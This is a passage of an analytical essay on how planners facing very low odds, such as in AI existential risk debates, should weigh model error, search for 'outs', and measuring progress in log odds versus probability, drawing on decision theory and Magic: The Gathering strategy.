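The grimmer the model, the more certain of it a planner must be to act on it. If both chances under the model were ten times smaller, 0.2% and 0.02%, the break-even credence would fall to about 0.9%, and the planner would have to be more than 99% sure of the model. In the earlier example with two outs, halving both probabilities didn't change the best move, because the player lost every other game regardless. Here the other situations can be won, so a planner who exaggerates how bad things are may choose the wrong plan.

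Overconfidence about the out has the opposite effect on the comparison. If the planner believes the out-specific plan wins 2% of the time under the grim model, but it really wins 1%, the true break-even credence is about 3.8%. A planner who is 95% sure of losing will then choose wrongly.

These figures are invented, and the 20-point loss matters most. If the out-specific plan won 48% of the time in the milder situation, it would lose only 2 points there, and the break-even credence in that situation would rise to about 47%. A planner who was only slightly more than 50% confident in the diagnosis could then commit to the out. A planner might start by estimating what a plan gives up, since that is often easier than estimating how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong.

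A compromise can also beat both plans. Suppose a third plan keeps part of the preparation for the out and wins 1.5% of the time if the grim model is right and 45% of the time if it is wrong. If we think there is a 10% probability that the model is wrong, the third plan's overall chance of winning is about 5.9%. It is the best of the three when that probability is between about 3% and 21%, so someone with ordinary doubts about the diagnosis needn't choose either extreme.

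Two people who both put humanity's chance at 0.5% can have good reason to act differently, because one may mean the chance if their model is right and the other a final estimate that allows for mistakes in the model. If 0.5% is the final estimate for generic play, the credence in a helpful error can be only about 0.6%, given the win rates in the table. The out-specific plan then wins about 2.2% of the time and is clearly better. If 0.5% is only the figure under the model, the planner hasn't yet made the calculation that would decide between the plans.

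### How likely the diagnosis is to be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, study what happens when someone argues for an extremely small probability and the argument may itself contain a mistake. Their main case is the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

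P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety argument supplies only the first of the two conditional probabilities. When that number is tiny, the other term can be much larger.

The same formula applies to a tiny chance of success. Suppose an argument puts humanity's chance of success at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of success would be 10% if it were. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the argument's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

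Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it to a case, and in the calculation. One of their examples is Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert, an error that checking their calculations would not have caught.

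An error rate of one in a thousand would hardly affect the choice in the break-even example, where the planner needs a credence of 8.3%. Because the grim model in that example is not extreme, the planner would have to think it much less reliable than a well-checked physics calculation for the possibility of error to change the choice. Forecasts about advanced AI are plausibly that unreliable, since they rely on a chain of judgements about technology and institutions, without an established theory. But a flaw in an argument for failure doesn't make success likely. The planner still has to estimate the chance of success without the argument, and may find other reasons to think it low.

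The direction of the error also matters. Yudkowsky warned that surprises usually make hard problems harder. Suppose a planner thinks the grim model has a 60% chance of being right, a 30% chance of being too hopeful (in which case every plan fails), and a 10% chance of being too grim. The out-specific plan then wins 4.2% of the time and generic play about 5.1%. Generic play's lead has grown from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points because the bad surprises reduce the probability of the only situation in which the out-specific plan was better. A pessimist about surprises can therefore have more reason to play generically, as long as they still allow for some helpful ones.

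People who keep assuming that their plan's requirements will hold make the problem worse. One reader of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* described planners who think only about worlds in which their plans might work, and said that after doing this a couple of times they are living in a fantasy. The reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that people get to do this about once. If assumptions are independent and each is 30% likely to be true, a planner who makes one is preparing for 30% of the possibilities, and a planner who makes three is preparing for 2.7%. The second planner will overlook any better plan that works in the other 97.3%.

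Misjudging a position can affect play even in a game with complete rules and thousands of recorded matches. In *In-Game Positioning*, the Magic writer Jadine Klomparens recalls a week when she believed her deck, Ramunap Red, could hardly beat another called Temur Energy. She felt behind as soon as an opponent's early play revealed that deck, and she constantly played as though she were losing badly. To her surprise, she sometimes won. She later decided it had been far too early in those games to know who was behind. She doesn't count the games or compare them with games she played differently, so we can't tell from her account how many more she would have won without the mistake.

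Klomparens suggests that a player needs a miracle only if the opponent's cards on the table would end the game within two turns, whatever the player did with the cards already in hand. She argues that a player with more time should never play as if they were that far behind, because a few draws on each side can change a game more than people expect. She thinks players exaggerate how often they need a miracle.

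When a position does pass the test, she advises playing to outs without hesitation. In her example, the opponent has 3 life and will win next turn with two large creatures and a Walking Ballista, a creature that grows when its owner spends mana on it. The player has one card, Abrade, which can destroy one of them. Drawing Lightning Strike would win the game no matter which creature the player destroys, but if the Ballista is gone, drawing Ahn-Crop Crasher could win too. The player should therefore destroy the Ballista, and doesn't need to think about the opponent's hand.

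When the player is losing slowly, she instead advises trying to improve the quality of future draws without relying on any one of them. For example, if the player's best card is Liliana of the Veil and the opponent can cancel it with Logic Knot, the player should hold Liliana back. Any later draw that makes the opponent discard cards then becomes more useful, because it can remove Logic Knot before the player casts Liliana. This is mostly generic play, since several different draws would help.

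A short horizon is a sensible test because a forecast of the next two turns can go wrong in far fewer ways than a forecast about AI over several years. But the test is a rule of thumb, and its result is unclear in Craig Jones's case. Duke thought that Jones could have lasted a few more turns by killing Ruel's creature, but that he was right to play for the Lightning Helix.

### The logistic success curve

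In the break-even example, a milder situation with only a 10% chance of being real decided the choice. Yudkowsky's picture of a "logistic success curve" helps to explain why this can happen. On this picture, work adds to the log odds of success. With x for the log odds in natural logarithms, where one bit is about 0.69 units, the probability of success is

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The slope of the curve, the rate at which p rises as x rises, is p × (1 − p). It is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and 0.0099 when the chance is 1%. Work that adds 0.1 to the log odds therefore raises a 1% chance by about 0.1 percentage points and a 50% chance by about 2.5, which is about 25 times as much.

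A planner who doesn't know how hard the problem is can multiply each slope by the probability of being at that point on the curve. Suppose the planner thinks there is an 80% probability that the chance of success is 0.1%, a 15% probability that it is 5%, and a 5% probability that it is 50%.

| Chance of success | Planner's credence | Slope | Credence × slope | Share of the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
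| 0.1% | 80% | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 4% |
| 5% | 15% | 0.0475 | 0.0071 | 35% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 61% |

The planner thinks the situation is probably desperate, yet 96% of the expected gain from a small effort comes from the possibility that it isn't. The planner still shouldn't assume an even chance of success, because over a third of that gain comes from worlds where the chance is 5%, and work that helps only at even odds would miss that share.

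The calculation resembles the one in which hopeless situations dropped out of the comparison between two moves. A planner should give most weight to the worlds in which the choice matters, and these include worlds in which the grim diagnosis is wrong. In this sense, the chance that the planner's model is too pessimistic is an out, and generic play is often the best preparation for it. The objection from "generic-looking EV" can therefore be stated entirely in Ladish's terms, as the claim that planners' lists of outs tend to omit the most valuable one.

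If the diagnosis is wrong because the problem is easy, extra work still adds little, since the slope at a 99% chance of success is as small as at 1%. In the break-even example, if generic play won 99% of the time in the milder situation and the out-specific plan won 98%, the break-even credence would rise from 8.3% to about 64%. Model error therefore matters to a planner mainly when it would leave the result in doubt.

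All this assumes that a unit of effort moves the log odds equally far in every world, and nobody in the 2022 exchange gave evidence for that. If the amount varies, each row of the table has to be multiplied by the amount for that row. For the 0.1% worlds to supply as much of the gain as the worlds with even odds, work would have to move the log odds about 16 times as far there. Work in the desperate worlds might be more productive if hardly anyone is attempting the parts that a hard problem requires, or less productive because the problem is harder.

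The assumption fails for the two plans in the break-even example. Compared with generic play, the out-specific plan multiplies the odds of success by about ten if the grim model is right and cuts them by more than half if it is wrong, so no single figure for the effect of effort describes both cases. The curve can show a planner where small general improvements help most, but to choose between a specific plan and a general one, the planner has to estimate how each would do in both cases.

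The slope is also a poor guide to the effect of large changes. A discovery that multiplied the odds of success by 99 would raise a 1% chance to 50% and a 50% chance to 99%, a gain of 49 percentage points in each case. If such a discovery is equally likely in both worlds, and the planner thinks the 1% world is much more probable, most of the expected benefit comes from the 1% world.

This is probably the best theoretical support for Ladish, because an out by definition turns a losing position into a winnable one, and that takes a large step. A planner who works on many small improvements should think mostly about the middle of the curve, but one with a real prospect of a breakthrough has no reason to neglect the bottom. Much then depends on whether breakthroughs are equally likely in both worlds. They may well be rarer in the desperate world, and this may be part of the reason it is desperate.

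### Possibilities nobody can name

Standard decision theory starts from a complete list of situations, so it can't directly guide someone who hasn't thought of out C. Economists and philosophers call this condition unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person knows what might happen but not which possibility will occur.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, propose a rule for revising probabilities after discovering a new possibility. The events the player already knew about should keep their relative probabilities, so if A was twice as likely as B before the player noticed C, it should remain so afterwards. The player then adds C to the table and recalculates each move's chance of winning.

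Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that this rule sometimes fails. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This changes how you interpret what you saw, so an affair becomes less likely even relative to the other explanations you had already considered, such as that the two are just good friends.

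A planner's evidence for an out can change in the same way. Suppose a research group takes a promising experiment as a sign that method A will work, then learns of an equipment flaw that would produce the same result. The group should now think method A is less likely to work relative to method B, which rested on other evidence. Since the best move depends on how likely the outs are relative to each other, the group has to reconsider A and B as well as add the new possibility to its list.

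A planner may also suspect that the list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) models this case by letting people assign a probability to an outcome other than those they can currently name. In general, they also have to judge how good or bad that outcome might be. But when every outcome is either a win or a loss, the planner only has to estimate how often each plan would win if something unforeseen happened.

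The two sides disagree about that estimate, and a planner can calculate its limits. In the example with A and B, preparing for A led normal play by 3.5 percentage points. Suppose the player thinks that an unforeseen out will come up in 10% of games, all of which had been written off as lost. To catch up, normal play would have to win at least 35 percentage points more of those games than preparing for A does. That is plausible if preparing for A leaves the player with almost nothing on the table, but much less plausible if the player gives up only one card. If the player expects unforeseen outs in only 2% of games, normal play can't catch up even by winning all of them.

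## Theory: when finding an out is the binding task

A planner with no outs, or only poor ones, can carry out existing plans, look for better ones, or prepare for an opening that nobody can describe yet. The binding task is the one where an extra unit of effort would most raise the chance of success. Ladish told people without outs to start looking for some. That is good advice if searching is the binding task, but otherwise it can divert effort from work that would help more.

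### Ten units of effort

Suppose a planner has ten units of effort, such as months of work or grants. Each unit spent on a known plan adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of success. Each unit spent on search has a 3% chance of finding an out, and an out gives a 20% chance of success after four more units of work. The planner can spend at most six units on search, because an out found later would leave too few units to use it.

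Six units of search find an out with probability 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 16.7%. If the planner finds one, it spends the last four units executing that out. Otherwise, it spends them on the known plan.

| Known plan's gain per unit | All ten units on the known plan | Six units of search, then four of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1% | 3.34% + 0.33% = 3.7% |
| 2.5 points | 25% | 3.34% + 8.33% = 11.7% |

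The same search nearly quadruples the chance of success in the first case and cuts it by more than half in the second. In both cases the search finds nothing 83% of the time, so a failed search does not prove that the planner was wrong to try.

To see where the advice changes, write g for the known plan's gain per unit. A unit of search costs g points, because the planner could have spent it on the known plan. It has a 3% chance of finding an out worth 20 points, but carrying out that out takes four more units away from the known plan. Search is therefore worthwhile when

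0.03 × (20 − 4g) > g,

which is true if g is below about 0.54. This assumes that the planner stops searching as soon as an out turns up and puts any spare units into the known plan. Doing so raises the 11.7% in the table to about 12.8% and makes almost no difference to the 3.7%.

So search is the binding task when known plans are weak, new outs are findable, and enough time remains to use them. A low chance of success isn't enough by itself. A planner with the 0.1-point plan and only a 0.3% chance per unit of finding an out would do better to stay with the plan, even though it succeeds just 1% of the time. So would a planner with only four units left.

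The order of work matters too. If the planner spends the first four units on the 0.1-point plan, only two units of search can still lead to a usable out, and the overall chance is about 2.0% instead of 3.7%.

Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, study a similar problem. An entrepreneur has a deadline and an initial idea that may be fundamentally flawed. She can work on that idea or look for an alternative, which she would then need to develop. Suppose effort costs her nothing and the two routes would be equally good if she had unlimited time. If the deadline is far enough away, she should look for an alternative first, then return to the initial idea when too little time remains to develop a new one. They call this last stage a Hail Mary, after the long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game.

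When effort is costly, an entrepreneur who is optimistic about her idea and has plenty of time should try it first, because early success would save her further work. But this delays her search and lowers her overall chance of success. Carnehl and Schneider use this to explain why start-ups launch products before doing customer research. More confidence in the idea can make success less likely by delaying the search further. A tighter deadline can raise her chance of success by making her search first.

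### What a failed search reveals

The planner in the ten-unit model knows that each unit of search has a 3% chance of finding an out. A real planner has to guess this figure and should lower the guess after each failure. Suppose they think the chance is equally likely to be 6% per unit or zero because there is no out to find. After six failures, the probability that an out exists falls to about 41%, and the estimated chance per unit falls from 3% to 2.4%. If the alternative is the 0.1-point plan and they have enough time, they should keep searching until they have failed 39 times in a row.

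In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) considers someone who must spend resources to think up new approaches to a problem. Each approach may be sound or flawed, and the problem may be easy or hard. A sound approach takes longer on average to succeed if the problem is hard, so an approach that fails may be flawed or may just need more time. A solver who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it, but one who doesn't know should sometimes go back to abandoned approaches.

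In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and sound approaches succeed at twice the rate on an easy problem as on a hard one. The solver should work on one approach for 1.06 units of time, then on a second for just as long. If neither has succeeded by then, the probability that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to about 69%. The probability that the first approach is sound falls to 41% while the solver works on it, then rises to 43% after the work on the second, because the second failure is evidence that the problem is hard, which would help explain the first. The solver should then divide their time between the two approaches for a while before thinking up a third.

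The solver in Wu's model has no deadline. If even hard problems can be solved, and the first approach was worth starting, the solver should never permanently stop looking for new approaches. If hard problems are impossible, the solver should give up after some number of approaches. Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who shares the rewards with an investor will stay with each approach too long and try too few new ones. People may therefore search too little for new approaches even when finding one is what limits success.

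### Weitzman's rule

A planner with several possible outs to investigate must decide where to start. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes the options as closed boxes. The searcher pays to open a box and see the reward inside, and can keep only the best reward found.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation price. This is the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it immediately and opening the box with that reward as a fallback. If opening takes no time, the reservation price z is the number for which

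cost of opening = expected amount by which the box's reward exceeds z,

where a reward below z counts as an excess of zero. The searcher should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best reward found is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

His example is a company that wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two technologies it could develop. It can use only one of them in the end, and the interest rate is 10% per period.

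| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 20%, otherwise 0 |
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Value of the best programme that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The company should develop omega first, even though it costs more, takes longer and is worth much less by itself. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't need to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Weitzman concludes that unlikely options with large payoffs are often the ones to examine early. In this example, though, developing omega first improves the result by less than 1%.

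Long shots lose this advantage when every success is worth the same, as in a game that can only be won or lost. The reservation price then depends on the chance of success per unit of cost. An option with a 5% chance of success that costs a quarter of a unit to test should come before one with a 30% chance that costs three units, but only because it costs so much less to test.

But outs differ in value. One might give a 20% chance of winning and another 60%. If a planner has time to carry out only one, Weitzman's general rule applies, with rewards measured in percentage points of success. In the ten-unit model, each unit of search gives up the g points that the known plan would have added, so the reservation price of search is 20 − g/0.03, or about 16.7 with the 0.1-point plan. The planner's fallback is to spend the last four units on the known plan, which adds only 0.4 points, so they should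 search. Setting the reservation price equal to the fallback, 4g, gives the same threshold of 0.54 as before.

The rule also shows when an out is good enough. A planner who has found an out worth 10% should keep looking for one worth 20% while there is time, because 10% is below 16.7%. A planner who has found one worth 18% should use it.

Weitzman warns that the rule can fail when the searcher has a binding deadline or can open only some of the boxes. If the company could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. He expects a deadline to favour less risky options, so long shots are better tried early in a search than near its end.

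He also notes that the formula can include the risk that examining an option causes an accident that ends the search and destroys every reward. If that risk is 1% per unit of search, each unit lowers a 25% chance of success by 0.25 percentage points, but a 1% chance by only 0.01. A planner who considers only the chance of success will therefore count the same risk as a smaller loss when the situation is already worse.

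Another assumption is that the searcher must open a box before taking its contents. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this assumption and shows that the best order and the best time to stop can both change. Taking a box unopened saves the inspection cost, but its contents may be disappointing. A planner near a deadline may face this choice, because testing an out could leave too little time to use it.

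Weitzman's searcher also knows about every box from the beginning. Pavan and Fershtman (2020), in *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, let the searcher look for undiscovered boxes and show that this search has its own reservation price. Known boxes affect that price only through what they reveal about the chance of finding others. Once the searcher begins looking for new boxes, they may return to the ones they already knew about only if the search becomes less productive.

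### Complicating the position

A planner can search well and still find no outs. In his article for Wizards of the Coast, Duke advises Magic players who can't list their outs to complicate the game, partly by trading fewer creatures. His advice to players who are ahead helps explain why. Suppose one player has eleven cards to work with and the other has nine. If each loses three, leaving eight and six, the gap is still two cards, but the stronger player's lead grows from 22% to 33%.

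Complicating the game isn't quite generic play, because it helps only a player who really is behind. But it doesn't require a list of outs, and it can be the right choice even when the player has a fair amount of doubt about who is losing. Suppose it raises the chance of winning from 3% to 6% if the player is behind, but lowers it from 50% to 45% if the game is even. The player should then complicate unless they think there is at least a 37.5% chance that the game is even.

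Complicating the situation also helps because an opponent may make mistakes, but not every planner has an opponent. A struggling company may benefit if a larger rival expands too quickly, while an engineer looking for a fault in a bridge has no rival whose mistakes could help.

### Preparing for an opening nobody can describe

Yudkowsky hoped for a surprise that people would be ready to use, and he thought the particular miracle a planner was counting on was much less likely than a miracle of some kind. A reader of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* suggested a related phrase, increasing your "luck surface area."

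Preparation of this kind can be a third use of the ten units. Suppose an opening has a 5% chance of arriving whatever the planner does, and that using it would bring success. If each unit of preparation raises the chance of being able to use the opening by 8 percentage points, it raises the overall chance of success by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points. That is four times the gain from the 0.1-point plan but below the 0.54 threshold, so the planner should still search first. Searching for up to six units and preparing with the rest succeeds about 4.8% of the time, compared with 4% for preparation alone. If the opening were more than about 6.7% likely, the planner should spend all ten units on preparation.

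Nobody can estimate these figures well for an opening they can't describe. Preparing for such an opening amounts to generic play, but it can still require different actions from steady work on the current plan, most clearly keeping a reserve.

Suppose an opening would give a 20% chance of success but take four units of effort to use. A planner who has already spent everything can't use it. Four units spent on the 0.1-point plan add only 0.4 points, so it is worth holding them back if the opening is more than 2% likely to appear, even if they go to waste when it doesn't. With the 2.5-point plan, the opening would have to be more than 50% likely.

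### Work that many plans would need

A planner can also make an unknown plan more likely to succeed by building something the plan will probably need, as Ladish was trying to do in 2022.

In the ten-unit model, suppose the planner spends the first unit on a component that cuts the work of executing any out from four units to two. That leaves seven units for searching. With the 0.1-point plan as the fallback, the chance of success rises from 3.7% to about 4.1%, even though the planner built the component without knowing what the out would be. If only half of the possible outs could use it, the chance would be about 3.5%, and the planner would have done better to start searching at once. Such work is generic play if most outs would need it, but a bet on particular outs if few would.

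In 2022, one reader compared the most promising plans to tidying a codebase, which makes bugs easier to find. Work of this kind increases the chance that later searches will succeed. If each unit of search has a 3% chance of finding an out, a planner with six units left who spends one on tidying improves the overall odds if it raises that chance above about 3.6% for the other five. With nineteen units left after tidying, about 3.2% would be enough, so tidying is most valuable early.

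The reader thought tidying was a very different approach from playing to outs. It is generic, since nobody has to know where the bugs are. But tidying may remove only a few bugs by accident, and it helps with the rest only if somebody later looks for them. A planner who keeps tidying until the deadline leaves no time for that search.

### Whether "find your outs" is empty advice

The reader who favoured "generic-looking EV" objected that Ladish's phrase amounted to learning more about the game. Another reader said that "play to your outs" gave the illusion of a strategy but didn't direct attention anywhere especially useful. They have a point, because a person told to find outs still doesn't know where to look and could describe almost any project as a search for one.

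In Ladish's defence, the advice moves effort away from local gains and toward paths that end in a win. With the 0.1-point plan, following it means giving up six units of dependable progress and accepting an 83% chance of getting nothing in return. Few people would do that by default, and even Carnehl and Schneider's rational entrepreneur puts it off. With the 2.5-point plan, following the advice would be a serious mistake. The advice isn't empty, since it is right in one case and badly wrong in the other, but people can't work out from a slogan which case they are in.

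Card players also have a method for finding outs. In *Winning Games You've Lost*, written for Star City Games, Emma Handy tells a losing player to imagine the best possible series of draws and check whether it would win. If it would, the player works backwards from it to see how many lands they need, how long they must survive, and how many useless cards they can draw and still win. The player then asks how the opponent would try to stop them. If the opponent can cancel one spell, for example, the player may need to draw two copies of the winning card. Someone who only looks for the best improvement each turn may never ask whether those improvements lead to a win.

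Handy describes using this method in a tournament game against an opponent with Griselbrand, a huge creature that restores its owner's life points when it deals damage. She decided she had no realistic way to win that turn and would lose if Griselbrand survived, so she planned her attack around removing it. Her plan gave the opponent two turns to assemble another huge creature, which he did, and she lost about a turn before she would have won. She still stood by her choice but said another line of play might have been correct. One loss is weak evidence against the method, but it shows how many judgements a player still has to make after working out what a win requires.

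The method is harder to use outside a card game, because a planner may not be able to describe a perfect draw in enough detail to work backwards from it. Someone who already judges every project by how much it raises the chance of success gains nothing from Ladish's phrase, since they will look for an out whenever doing so is worthwhile. The phrase is more useful to people who measure their work by visible progress on a weak plan, and it may harm people who have a good plan and find it dull.

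## Theory: counting progress in log odds instead of probability

On Yudkowsky's scale, doubling the odds of survival earns one bit of dignity whatever the starting odds, but the resulting change in probability depends heavily on them.

| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

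Yudkowsky wrote of doubling the chance, which works only at long odds, since doubling a 50% chance would make survival certain.

Suppose a planner who puts the chance of survival at 0.001% has three plans, which would raise it to 0.0011%, 0.002% or 0.016%. In log odds, the plans gain about 0.14 bits, 1 bit and 4 bits, though all three probabilities are still about 0%. An even chance is 16.6 bits from the starting point, so the third plan covers almost a quarter of the distance.

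Measuring progress in bits doesn't change which plan is best. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so if the planner knows what chance each plan would produce, both measures rank the plans in the same order. The planner can also make a small gain feel real by multiplying the probability by the population. With eight billion people alive, a gain of 0.001 percentage points is 80,000 lives on average.

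### A unit that optimists and pessimists can share

One reader of Yudkowsky's post disagreed with most of its factual claims but liked measuring progress in log odds, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what a piece of work is worth. In the reader's example, an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a pessimist puts it at 99%. After researchers solve a problem that both consider very important, the optimist's estimate might fall to 10% and the pessimist's to 98%. The optimist's drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but in log odds the two are similar, at about 1.2 and 1.0 bits.

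Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit is worth about 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten. Strictly, the 3.3 bits measure the change in the logarithm of the probability. This is close to the change in log odds until you learn the last digit, which raises the chance of opening the lock from 10% to 100% and makes the log odds infinite.

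The shared unit depends on the earlier assumption that work moves the log odds equally far however hard the problem is. A third reader described a model in which that is true. Alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some threshold T, and the quality that researchers will reach is uncertain, with a logistic distribution of mean μ and spread s. Then

log odds of success = (μ − T)/s,

in natural logarithms. Work that raises μ by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the threshold is.

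The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality follows a normal distribution instead, raising the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation adds about 0.23 bits when the threshold is at the mean, and about 0.47 bits when the threshold is three standard deviations above it. The pessimist would then credit the same work with about twice as many bits as the optimist. Nobody knows the real distribution's shape, and one participant in the thread doubted that anyone's estimates were rigorous enough to do mathematics with.

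### Why log odds can't be the goal

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish took Yudkowsky to mean that people should maximise the log odds of survival. That advice is harmless when each plan leads to one known chance of survival, but it goes wrong when a plan might lead to several different chances and the planner averages their log odds.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example in which a fair coin decides whether humanity's chance of survival will be 0.1% or 1%, and the alternative is a flat 0.5%. The coin flip is better because it gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall. But the log odds of 0.1% and 1% are about −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, while a flat 0.5% has log odds of −7.64. Someone maximising average log odds would therefore take the flat 0.5%, and would even take a flat 0.32% over the coin flip.

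This happens because the logarithm is concave, meaning its curve gets flatter as it rises, so a fall from 0.5% to 0.1% loses more bits than a rise from 0.5% to 1% gains. (The comment mistakenly called the logarithm convex, but its arithmetic was right.) Log odds are concave only below 50%; above that they are convex, and the mistake reverses. A planner maximising average log odds would give up a 99.5% chance of survival for a coin flip between 99% and 99.9%, even though the flip averages only 99.45%.

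Such a planner may also refuse free information. Suppose a project has a 0.55% chance of success, and a free test would reveal whether its real chance is 0.1% or 1%, which are equally likely. A backup project has a 0.2% chance. With the test, the planner could switch to the backup if the result was 0.1%, which would raise the overall chance of success to the average of 0.2% and 1%, or 0.6%. But the average log odds would fall from −7.50 to −7.80 bits, so the planner would turn the test down.

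John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice between gambles, rule this out. One of them, independence, requires someone who prefers X to Y to also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to one between Y and Z. The theory also treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same final probabilities. When survival and extinction are the only outcomes, anyone who meets these conditions and prefers survival must maximise its probability, whether or not they learn the result of the coin flip first.

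*On expected utility, part 2* argues for this kind of consistency with tickets that save lives. You hold a ticket that certainly saves one person, and you pay a dollar to swap it for a coin flip that saves five on heads. If it lands heads, you pay another dollar to swap those five for a second flip that saves fifteen on heads. If you would make both swaps, you should also prefer the whole package, a 25% chance of saving fifteen, to saving one person for certain, even though the package has a 75% chance of saving no one.

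The axioms allow people to maximise the logarithm of their money. As *Weird Things About Money* explains, they permit ordinary caution about gambles if it comes from how people value the outcomes. For example, a second million dollars can be worth less to you than the first. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a probability of survival, because the outcome is either survival or extinction.

The objector also asked whether uncertainty about logic should count in the same way as uncertainty about physical chance. A planner might be unsure both whether a mathematical method works and whether funding will arrive. A planner who maximises probability can combine these uncertainties in any order, but one who averages log odds has to choose which to resolve before taking the logarithm, and the choice changes the answer.

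One participant answered that a unit of measurement needn't be a goal, since people measure wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. Yudkowsky's account of his own effort supports this reading. He wrote that he worked hardest, partly burning himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort matters more where the logistic curve is steeper. If bits were the goal, a bit gained at 50% would be worth no more than a bit gained at 0.1%.

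Another reader noticed that treating bits as the goal removes the reason to prepare for being wrong. In the earlier example, a planner unsure how desperate the situation was gave only 5% credence to even odds of survival, but that possibility supplied 61% of the expected gain in survival probability from a small effort. If the planner counts average log odds instead, it supplies only 5% of the gain, and the world where survival is almost hopeless gets 80% of the weight, which removes the best argument for generic play.

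### The gambler's bankroll

One reply to the lottery objection was that people should maximise the probability of survival in the long term, but can aim for gains in log odds in the short term. Similarly, a gambler who expects many more good bets stakes only part of their money on each one.

The gambler's method is the Kelly rule. Suppose a bet at even money wins with probability p, and the gambler stakes a fraction f of their money. A win multiplies their money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the average growth in the logarithm of their money is

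p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f).

This is largest when f = 2p − 1. A gambler who wins 60% of bets should therefore stake 20% of their money each time. After ten bets, staking everything gives a higher average, about 6.2 times the starting money compared with 1.5 times under the Kelly rule, but leaves 99.4% of gamblers broke.

The reply used a bet that doubles the gambler's money 51% of the time and bankrupts them otherwise. It gave three conditions for refusing: the gambler expects more chances for proportional gains, doesn't expect later chances that add a lump sum, and will eventually have so much money that more of it is worth less. For survival, the third condition holds because the logistic curve flattens at the top, where extra bits add little probability.

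*Weird Things About Money* points out that the usual case for the Kelly rule relies on results over very many bets. A commenter on *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* asks what to do when the number of bets is large but finite. The advice should shift gradually toward maximising ordinary expected value as the last bet approaches, but maximising the logarithm never produces that shift.

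If the goal is survival, the shift can be calculated. Suppose a planner with a 0.1% chance of survival is offered a gamble that has a 51% probability of doubling the odds and a 49% probability of making extinction certain. If humanity still has a chance afterwards, the odds will definitely double some number of further times.

| Later doublings | Final chance without the gamble | Final chance with it |
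|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.102% |
| 4 | 1.576% | 1.583% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 34.3% |

The planner should take the gamble if the final chance of survival without it would be below about 2%, and refuse it otherwise. Refusing raises the chance of survival by sixteen percentage points if ten doublings are still to come, but slightly lowers it if none are.

Someone maximising average log odds would refuse the gamble in every row, because a zero chance of survival has log odds of minus infinity. They would also refuse a gamble with a 99.9% probability of raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 99% and a 0.1% probability of making extinction certain. So the reply justifies caution for a planner with many gains still to come, but it can't justify a permanent rule of maximising log odds.

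### If the gains are coming, the estimate is too low

The objector replied that if you expect repeated gains in log odds, your estimate of the chance of success should already be high. This follows from a rule called conservation of expected evidence, which requires your present estimate to equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one.

In the last row of the table, ten doublings of the odds raise the probability of survival from 0.1% to 50.6%. If 0.1% is the planner's honest estimate of eventual survival, the probability that all ten doublings will happen is at most 0.1/50.6, or about one in 500. If the planner is sure they will happen, the honest estimate is already 50.6%. The planner should still refuse the gamble, but that conclusion follows from ordinary probability and doesn't require log odds.

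At long odds, a planner should expect news to lower the log odds on average, as long as no likely news would lift the chance above 50%. In the free test, learning whether the chance was 0.1% or 1% would leave the average probability at 0.55% if there were no backup, but lower the average log odds by 0.8 bits. Yudkowsky similarly expected a handful of projects to add a few bits and more bad news to make the situation look worse.

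The objector allowed one exception, for someone who builds an estimate from the causes they can see and so might leave out future gains that have no visible source. Their 0.1% would then mean roughly "if things continue as they are now", and work could be expected to improve on it. This is coherent, but it makes 0.1% a baseline rather than the chance of survival, so two people could quote the same figure and disagree by a factor of hundreds about how likely survival is.

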